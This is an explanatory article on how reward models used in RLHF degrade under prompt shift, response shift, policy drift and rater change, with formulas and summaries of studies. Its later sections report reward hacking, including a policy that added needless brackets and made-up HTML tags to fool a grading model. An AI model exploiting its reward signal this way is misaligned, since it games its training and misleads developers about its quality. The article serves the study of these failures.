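# Which distribution shifts matter for reward models: new prompts, policy drift or new raters

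## What is a reward model, and what can change around it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that a higher score predicts that people would prefer the answer. It is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant. During RLHF, a language model may write hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to grade, so the reward model grades them instead.

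The choices used to train a reward model depend on the prompts, the language model that wrote the answers, the people who chose between them, and the instructions those people followed. Any of these can change after the reward model is trained. Statisticians call the mismatch between training data and later data a distribution shift. Reward models generally get worse under such shifts, but because the shifts have different causes, a remedy for one can be useless against another.

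### The training loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already been fine-tuned on examples of good answers, give it a prompt and sample two answers. A rater, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices into a preference dataset and fit the reward model to it. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

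The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt *x*, two answers *y₁* and *y₂*, and a score *r(x, y)*, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature; it worked in early RLHF and stuck.

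To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset, which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues show that it would not change the best policy either. So a score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another need not mean that the first answer is better.

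The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the label prefers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, \text{chosen}_i) > r(x_i, \text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured 72.3% accuracy for a public reward model on summaries similar to its training data, where guessing gives 50%. The model therefore disagreed with the label on more than a quarter of pairs even without a distribution shift. Accuracy also ignores margins, so an error counts the same whether the model's scores for the two summaries differ slightly or greatly.

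When the policy trains against the reward model, developers do not let it chase the score freely. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

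The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

The optimal policy π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its score over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*.

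The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses β = 0.05. At that setting, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7 if it scores a tenth of a point higher, and by about 22,000 if it scores half a point higher. Training only approximates this optimum, but the formula applies equally to mistaken scores, so an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point gets the same boost as one that deserves the extra half point.

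### Uses outside reinforcement learning

Reward models are also used when no policy is being trained. In the simplest case, best-of-N, developers sample N answers to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. They can give that answer to the user, or collect the top answers and fine-tune a model on them, which is called rejection sampling. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses in reasoning tasks by stage: choosing among answers or steps when a model responds, filtering synthetic training data, and supplying the reward during reinforcement learning. LeVine and colleagues add monitoring, which uses the reward model to check whether a deployed system's answers still show the behaviour its developers wanted.

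These uses expose a reward model to different amounts of change. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the policy already gives and doesn't change its weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that it typically ends up much further from the reference model in KL divergence than best-of-N does. A reward model that works well for picking the best of eight answers may therefore be a poor target for a long training run.

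### Three parts of a labelled example

A labelled example consists of a prompt, two answers and a verdict. Ackermann and colleagues write its probability as a product, and with a symbol *h* added for the rater and the rater's instructions, it reads:

$$p(x, y_1, y_2, \ell \mid h) = \underbrace{p(x)}_{\text{prompt}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}_{\text{answers}} \;\times\; \underbrace{p(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2, h)}_{\text{label}}$$

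The first part is the chance that this prompt comes up. The second is the chance that the language model writes these two answers to it. The third is the chance that this rater gives the label ℓ after reading the prompt and both answers. Each of the three shifts changes only one of these parts.

**Prompt shift** changes the first part. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, isolated it fairly well by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. The answers still changed along with the prompts, because a summary of a news story reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post, even when the same writer produces both. LeVine and colleagues separated the two changes by machine-translating either the prompts or the summaries into French,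 Spanish or German and leaving the other in English.

**Response shift** changes the second part. Lin and colleagues kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but had two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B write new answers. GPT-4 then judged these answers by the dataset's original protocol. Anyone who applies an existing reward model to a newer language model faces the same situation.

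**Policy drift** is the response shift caused by training the policy against the reward model. The labelled answers came from the policy's starting point, so they typically match the policy's own distribution of answers only for the first update, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. The Llama answers in the previous example do not count as drift, since neither Llama model had been trained against the reward models under test. The difference matters because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

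**Rater change** alters the third part. Doctors may replace crowd workers, an AI judge may replace people, or the same people may receive new instructions. This shift is easy to confuse with prompt shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a cautious answer that people like in a safety-critical setting and dislike in casual conversation. A rater who judges that way has not changed, because the label already depends on the prompt. Its other example, a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long, is a difference between raters.

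Most preference datasets mix many raters, and an ordinary reward model receives no information about which of them gave a label. It learns an average over the group:

$$p(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_h p(h)\, p(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2, h)$$

The average can change even if nobody changes their mind, because the mix of people p(h) can change, for example when a contractor moves its labelling to another country. Some rater shift may also be present from the start, because the paid labellers may differ from the eventual users. Lambert describes RLHF as relying on a proxy, in the hope that the preferences of paid labellers in a controlled setting mirror those of the users.

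### Unrepresentative labels and wrong labels

Under prompt shift and response shift, the old labels remain correct, but the old pairs no longer resemble the pairs that need scoring. The raters who preferred one Reddit summary to another would still prefer it today. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Their example is a survey on overcrowding that questions only people in a city's main square. Each answer is honest, but the survey includes few residents of the quieter outskirts.

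Rater change is a case of what they call concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the probability of each label changes. Their example is a medical system that predicts whether a patient will have complications. If the hospital later counts more events as complications, some old labels become wrong under the new definition. Similarly, if new instructions tell raters to favour short answers, an old pair in which the longer answer won may now teach the reward model the opposite of what its developers want.

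Covariate shift can do harm even though the old labels are right, and Ackermann and colleagues trace this harm to the limits of the reward model. If the reward model could represent human preferences perfectly, unlimited data from the starting policy would be enough, since a language model gives every possible answer at least some tiny probability. An imperfect reward model cannot fit every answer exactly, so it fits best where the data is dense. The best fit for the starting policy's answers is then different from the best fit for the current policy's answers, and more data from the starting policy only brings the reward model closer to the former. In their toy example, a very small network learns a bumpy reward surface. It is accurate around the starting policy but soon loses accuracy as the policy moves away.

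*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model scores each answer separately, but the score summarises how that answer fared against others, so it depends on which others were in the data. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can fit all of these choices, and which answer scores highest depends on how often each pair appears. Models that read both answers together avoid this dependence, at least in principle. The paper concludes that ordinary reward models need to be completely relearned for each new round of RLHF.

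Because covariate shift leaves the labels intact, developers can sometimes correct for it by giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. For policy drift, the correct weight is the probability of the example under the current policy πᵢ divided by its probability under the original policy π₁. The prompt part and the label part appear in both and cancel:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2 \mid x)}$$

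Reweighting the old data takes no new labels, because both policies' probabilities are available. But the old data must contain enough answers of the kind the new policy gives, a property known as coverage. Kouw and Loog show that the method can quickly break down even in one dimension. If the old data follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the new data follows one with the same mean and a variance above 2, the weights have infinite variance. A single example may then receive nearly all the weight.

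No such correction exists for a change of raters, because the label parts no longer cancel. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the new setting.

### Detection without new labels

Prompts and answers are visible, so in principle software can detect unusual ones. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that flags a pair of answers as suspicious when the reward model gives both low scores. It ranked a shifted example as more suspicious than an ordinary one 63% of the time for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% when both were translated, where guessing would give 50%. To catch 95% of the examples with translated answers, it would also have to flag about 71% of ordinary ones. This is weak for a shift as obvious as a change of language, perhaps partly because the detector relies on the absolute level of the scores,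 which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. The test covers only one reward model and one summarisation dataset, and better detectors may well exist.

Policy drift also has a direct measure, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether the new answers are better or worse.

A change of raters leaves no trace of this kind. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) explains why for credit scoring and fraud detection, and the argument applies directly to reward models. Any monitoring statistic that doesn't use labels is a function of the inputs, so if the input distribution stays the same, the statistic's distribution does too, even if the labels change. When Solozobov altered only the labels in historical data, none of the monitored quantities changed at all. This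 result follows from the mathematics, so the experiment confirms the argument more than it adds to it. A reward model's scores and apparent confidence would therefore look the same before and after a change of raters. Only new labels can reveal the change, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks to deal with annotator drift, but new data collection when an RL policy produces unusual outputs.

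| Shift | What changes | When it arises | Detectable without new labels? | Would more old data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | The chance of each prompt | During RL, if its prompts differ from the labelled ones; afterwards in best-of-N, data filtering and monitoring | Partly | Somewhat, if the old data includes similar prompts |
| Response shift from a different model | The chance of each answer, given the prompt | Mostly afterwards, when the reward model scores another model's answers | Partly | Somewhat, if the old data includes similar answers |
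| Policy drift | The same part, moved by optimisation against the reward model | During RL, from the second update on; the next training round inherits it | Partly: KL divergence shows the distance but not the damage | Little; reweighting can help while coverage lasts |
| Rater change | The chance of each label, given the prompt and answers | Usually between training rounds or after deployment; from the start if raters and users differ | No | No; it reinforces the old standard |

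### Shifts that arrive together

Outside controlled experiments, these shifts usually happen together. Suppose a company extends its chatbot to medical questions. The prompts are new, the answers are longer and more technical, and the company hires doctors to judge them. If the old reward model agrees with the doctors less often than it agreed with the original raters, developers cannot tell from the drop in pairwise accuracy which of the three changes caused it. Kouw and Loog regard such combinations as the hardest setting, where learning is often impossible unless the old and new data are related in a way developers can exploit.

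Much of the research has the same difficulty separating one shift from another. A common experiment trains a reward model on one public preference dataset and tests it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They acknowledge that prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies may all differ between any two of them. They call this a compound shift and say their experiments cannot separate its components.

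Separating these shifts requires collecting new labels. If the doctors judge a sample of the old pairs, any disagreement with the old labels beyond the usual disagreement among raters comes from the rater change. If the original raters judge the new model's answers to the old prompts, any drop in the reward model's accuracy on those answers comes from the response shift.

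## How much accuracy does a reward model lose on new prompts and on new responses?

In a 2023 study by LeVine and colleagues, a reward model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on translated prompts and nearly 7 on translated responses. They translated the prompts and responses separately and kept the original preference labels, since someone who prefers one English summary to another will probably prefer its French translation too. In later tests, newer models had similar or larger losses on new responses. The small loss on new prompts is harder to interpret, because a reward model whose scores don't depend on the prompt loses no accuracy when only the prompt changes.

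### The translation experiment

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, built the reward model on DeBERTa, a small language model designed to read text rather than write it. In each test example, the prompt was a text to summarise, and a person had chosen between two summaries of it. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into one language at a time. The table gives averages over French, Spanish and German.

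| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model originally scored 22.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Translating the prompts removed about 9% of that advantage, and translating the summaries removed about 30%. Translating both lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, slightly less than the sum of the two separate losses. Accuracy on translated summaries varied little by language, from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

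Some of the larger loss may come from the translation rather than the reward model. Translation software can add mistakes to a good summary or hide the faults of a bad one, so the original label may no longer hold. A badly translated prompt affects the label less, because both summaries remain as the rater saw them. The mismatch between an English prompt and a French summary is a less likely cause, because accuracy was even lower when both were in French.

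### Overconfidence on slightly unusual answers

The last column of the table measures calibration. A reward model's confidence in a verdict is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the answer with the higher score. LeVine and colleagues sorted the verdicts into ten bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

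$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 90% confident in its choice on each of 100 pairs and correct on 70 of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that bin is 20 points. Translating the summaries raised the calibration error from 14.5% to 20.0%, while translating the prompts lowered it to 10.8%.

LeVine and colleagues tested how the effect grows with the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words with rising probability. As they changed more of the words in the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident about slightly altered summaries. With heavier changes, confidence fell as well, and the model was better calibrated on near-gibberish than on ordinary summaries. A well-calibrated model can still be useless, for example if it is 50% confident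 and right half the time. The translations had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words, which puts them in the overconfident range. The researchers do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and they note that the labels may no longer be correct for heavily altered summaries.

This pattern also limits their low-score detector, which ranks pairs by an energy score borrowed from image and text classification:

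$$E(x, y_1, y_2) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

Energy is high when both answers get low scores. The detector identified shifted examples better than the reward model's own confidence did, and it improved as the text was more heavily damaged. It is therefore weak on slightly unusual answers, where the reward model is overconfident. Even when both prompts and summaries were translated, catching 95% of the shifted examples would mean flagging 60% of the ordinary ones.

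### Does the reward model use the prompt?

When LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy fell less than they had expected. Random words contain no information about the original text, so the model's scores must have depended largely on the summaries alone. Some of what people like in a summary, such as clear writing, is visible without the source. But a model that scores summaries this way cannot distinguish an accurate summary from a well-written summary of something else, so its small loss on translated prompts is weak evidence that it stays accurate on unfamiliar ones.

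*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested more directly whether newer reward models use the prompt. Each set in the benchmark has four answers to the same task in different styles, and four prompts that each suit a different answer. In one set, a terse, formal answer about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. For any two answers, that order would be right under one of their prompts and wrong under the other, so pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%. The model would rank the right answer first for one prompt in four, or 25% of the time.

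The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested reached 70% pairwise accuracy and chose the right answer out of four 49% of the time. Current reward models do use the prompt, but they often prefer an answer that doesn't fit it. They can also be sensitive to the prompt's wording. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers in the same order under three paraphrases of a prompt only 58% of the time, though this measure is strict because a single swap between two nearly equal answers counts as a failure. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the answers differ mainly in style, so the benchmark barely tests whether reward models check an answer's facts against the question.

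AI judges that receive written criteria have a similar weakness. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which answer each judge preferred without criteria, then added the criteria and measured accuracy. Where the criteria conflicted with the judge's original preference, accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap follows from the design, since the conflicting cases are the ones the judge got wrong at first.

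### Reworded answers and newer reward models

The finding about answers has held up better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the test, they kept the prompts and labels but had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the answers. Average accuracy fell from 75.2% on the original answers to 68.7% on paraphrases, 66.2% on Spanish translations and 64.5% on French ones. These losses of 6.5 to 10.7 points are similar to or larger than the 6.6-point loss in the 2023 experiment.

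The paraphrases are the most informative case because they remain fluent English. The researchers checked 40 of them by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. But they did not check whether the better answer was still better, and GPT-4.1 may have polished some clumsy answers enough that they were no longer worse. The test set was also small, at 200 pairs. Razin and colleagues never changed the prompts while holding the answers fixed, so their experiment cannot confirm or correct the 2-point loss on new prompts.

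Answers from an unfamiliar source can also shift scores in a consistent direction. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to the same 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the answers of the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. A developer who reuses a reward model on a language model from another family may therefore get scores that are slightly too low.

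### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The finished policy still defines a score for every answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Researchers call this an implicit reward model and the ordinary kind an explicit one. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data. When they trained Google's Gemma 2B on a dataset of human choices from Anthropic, both kinds reached 70.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. On five other datasets, the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. Those datasets differ in prompts, answers and raters all at once, but the explicit model was also more accurate in the two controlled tests, one with news summaries and one with new Llama answers.

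Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two kinds of model learn. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises one answer's score usually raises the score of its paraphrase too. An implicit model's score depends on the probability of each word, so training can raise the score of one answer and lower that of its paraphrase. In a small demonstration, both kinds learned to score answers that agreed with a statement higher than answers that disagreed. On new wordings, such as "absolutely" and "nope", the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

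The contrast was less extreme on more realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for both kinds after training on UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased answers | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish answers | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback, French answers | 64.5% | 61.6% |
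| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models on every version of the chat data, but they sometimes lost more accuracy. On translated answers they lost 9 to 11 points, while the implicit models, which started much lower, lost 3 to 4. On maths and code the implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones. The advantage Lin and colleagues found for explicit models therefore applies to chat and summaries, but not to every kind of shift.

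### Transfer to other subjects

The same table shows that reward models transfer unevenly between subjects. Explicit models trained on chat were close to guessing on one set of maths problems but did as well on code as on chat. Those trained on maths transferred worse, scoring 97% on new maths pairs from the same dataset but 60% on code and 49% on chat, which is no better than guessing.

A change of subject also changes the responses and the standard for judging them. Maths answers look different from chat answers, and a maths label depends on whether the solution is correct, while a chat label may depend on tone, detail or helpfulness. These results therefore don't measure the effect of prompt shift alone. They do show that translation is a mild test, because a translated post still asks for the same kind of summary, judged by the same standard, while a new subject may require a skill that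 the training pairs never rewarded.

### How far real prompts move

The prompts people send to a deployed model also change on their own. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They made 192 comparisons of English prompts: 64 between earlier and later periods, 56 between user groups and 72 between places. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they barely overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, from different user groups 0.61, and from different places 0.05. In a small sample the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to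 include more explicit formatting instructions.

The study measured the effect on language models, not reward models. For each setting, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one model on the old prompts and another on prompts matched to the test, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answers. Across time, the model with older data lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. Across user groups and places, the mismatched model lost almost 90% and won 1 to 2%. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality.

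The size of the prompt shift cannot fully explain these results. Measured by MAUVE, user groups differed slightly less than time periods did, yet mismatched models lost twice as often across user groups as across time periods. One possible reason is that both models in the tests over time learned from the same early months, while the models for different user groups had no such shared data. Another is that WildChat's users talked to several OpenAI models, so the answers in the training data may also have differed between groups. The study is good evidence that prompts change a great deal within a year, but weaker evidence of how much that change hurts performance, and it does not establish how much accuracy a reward model would lose.

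### Repairs for prompt shift

The most direct way to recover accuracy on a new kind of prompt is to label pairs with such prompts and train on them. In the maths experiment by Razin and colleagues, explicit models trained on 1,000 maths pairs scored 97% on RewardMATH and 99% on the maths part of RewardBench, compared with 59% and 51% for models trained on chat. But the maths pairs replaced the chat pairs, and accuracy on chat fell from 75% to 49%. A developer who needs both subjects would have to mix the data, which Razin and colleagues did not try in this experiment. The maths pairs also matched the test in their answers and their standard of judgment, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new prompts alone.

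Reward models can also learn shortcuts from matched data. Implicit models trained on the same 1,000 pairs also scored 97% on RewardMATH, but only 52% on the maths part of RewardBench. They had apparently learned to recognise the wording of one dataset's good solutions rather than good solutions in general. A developer who adds matched prompts should therefore test on a second dataset in the same subject. The prompts used in reinforcement learning need matching too, because a mismatch may harm the trained policy.

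Seegmiller and Preum's comparison suggests that newer data helps modestly when prompts drift over time, at least for language models. The model that was also trained on recent prompts won about 54% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

A different repair is meant to make the reward model depend more on the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. A large error suggests that the answer is off-topic. They added this error to the reward model's training loss, so that training gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer also reflects the prompt better. Refusals of harmful requests also look off-topic, so the researchers switched the term off when the preferred answer had a much larger error than the rejected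 one.

The method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. RewardBench does not isolate the effect of new prompts, so the gain may come mainly from less reliance on length and flattery, the two biases that Lu and colleagues set out to reduce. The method could even increase the accuracy lost on new prompts, because a reward model that relies on the prompt is affected more when prompts are unfamiliar.

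## Why can a reward model pass its tests and still mislead the policy trained on it?

A test of a reward model averages its performance over answers like those in its training data. When a policy trains against the reward model, high-scoring answers become more common, so the errors that matter most are those that give bad answers high scores. A reward model can overrate one rare kind of answer with almost no effect on its test result, yet the policy can end up giving that kind of answer half the time.

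### How a policy finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of answer by 3 points and scores all others perfectly, and that this kind makes up 0.1% of the training answers. The model's mean squared error is 0.001 × 3² = 0.009. Only about 0.2% of test pairs contain an overrated answer, so getting all of these pairs wrong would lower its accuracy by just 0.2 points. In a test of 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by more than a point. If reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that half of its answers are of the overrated kind, the average overestimate rises from 0.003 points to 1.5.

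A move of that size doesn't need unusual settings. Suppose one answer in a thousand is overrated, worth −1 point but scoring 2, while ordinary answers are worth and score about 0. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by e^(2/β), so a β of 0.29 is enough to raise them from 1:999 to even. The policy's average score has then risen by one point while its true quality has fallen by half a point. At β = 0.05, nearly every answer would be overrated. Real training can reinforce only the answers that the policy gives, but a one-in-a-thousand answer will appear about 100 times in the first 100,000 samples.

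Shifts in responses are usually milder when they don't come from optimisation. If a different language model gave the overrated kind of answer ten times as often, the average overestimate would be only 0.03 points. Best-of-N selects for high scores, but the best of eight would be an overrated answer only 0.8% of the time, and N would have to be about 700 for that to happen half the time.

According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard test gives every answer from the reference model equal weight, whereas the trained policy's quality depends on an average in which each answer's weight grows exponentially with its score.

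A policy can find strange answers that earn high scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had a small language model grade solutions to maths problems, with access to the correct answer. When a policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on these grades without a KL penalty, its accuracy on test problems fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5%. In a similar run, a smaller policy added needless brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The judge was a prompted language model rather than a trained reward model, but both can give high scores to answers unlike any that their developers tested.

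The overrated feature can also be common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part *q* and a spurious part *s*:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

If confident answers also tend to be correct in the training data, a reward model that partly rewards confidence will predict the labels well. Optimising a policy against it then favours confidence in both correct and incorrect answers, so confidence can stop predicting correctness. The paper constructs a simple case in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

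Removing a known bias doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Developers might adjust a reward model until its scores no longer favour long answers on a fixed audit set. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the adjusted model will then pass the audit by construction, even if the policy trained on it is no better than before, or worse. The policy may exploit another feature instead.

### A bound on the error

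Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the reward model can misjudge a policy as a whole:

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}}_{\text{coverage coefficient}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}}_{\text{root mean squared error}}$$

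Here r̂ is the learned reward and r\* the true one. *J* is the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, which is the same under both rewards and cancels. D_train is the distribution of prompts and answers on which the reward model was trained, and D_π is the distribution that the policy now produces. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}}) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}} - 1\right)^{2}\right]$$

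The proof takes two steps. The average error on the policy's answers equals the average error on the training answers when each error is weighted by the ratio D_π/D_train. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this weighted average is at most the root mean square of the ratio, which is the coverage coefficient, times the root mean square of the error.

In the worked example, overrated answers go from 0.1% to 50%, a ratio of 500, and ordinary answers go from 99.9% to 50%, a ratio of about 0.5. The mean squared ratio is 0.001 × 500² + 0.999 × 0.5², or about 250. The coverage coefficient is its square root, about 15.8. The root mean squared error is √0.009, or about 0.095. Their product is 1.5, the same as the actual overestimate. (Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling the scores changes both sides of the inequality equally.)

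The bound is this tight only because the policy moved straight towards answers the reward model scored wrongly. Had it moved to an equally rare kind of answer that the reward model scored correctly, the coefficient would still be 15.8, but the actual error would be close to zero. The bound therefore gives the worst case and doesn't predict the actual error. It is also hard to use in practice because, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise labels don't normally reveal the squared error. The coefficient can also grow very quickly with the length of an answer. If each of 100 words independently raised the mean squared ratio by 10%, the coefficient would reach about 117.

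Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the policy, so prompt shift and policy drift can compound. If new prompts contributed a factor of 2 in the worked example, the guarantee would weaken from 1.5 points to 3. The bound doesn't cover a change of raters because it assumes that the true reward stays the same.

The KL penalty limits the coverage coefficient only loosely, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio and chi-squared divergence on its square. The policy in the worked example has a KL divergence of about 2.8 from its starting point. A policy that moved 10% of its answers to a kind that was originally one in a million would have a KL divergence of only about 1.1, but a coverage coefficient of 100. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) argues that a chi-squared penalty can guard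 against such exploitation better than the usual KL penalty, and reports better results with it in four settings, including RLHF.

### From misjudged answers to a worse policy

Overestimating a policy doesn't always make it worse. If the overrated answers were also the best ones, the error would do no harm. Theorists therefore also study regret, the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produced. It splits into three parts:

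$$\underbrace{J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{best policy underrated}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most zero}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}$$

When training succeeds, the trained policy π̂ scores at least as high on the learned reward as any other policy, so the middle part is zero or negative. Regret can then be large only if the reward model underrates the best policy, overrates the trained one, or both. In the worked example, ignoring the KL penalty, the three parts are 0, −1 and 1.5, so the regret is 0.5 points.

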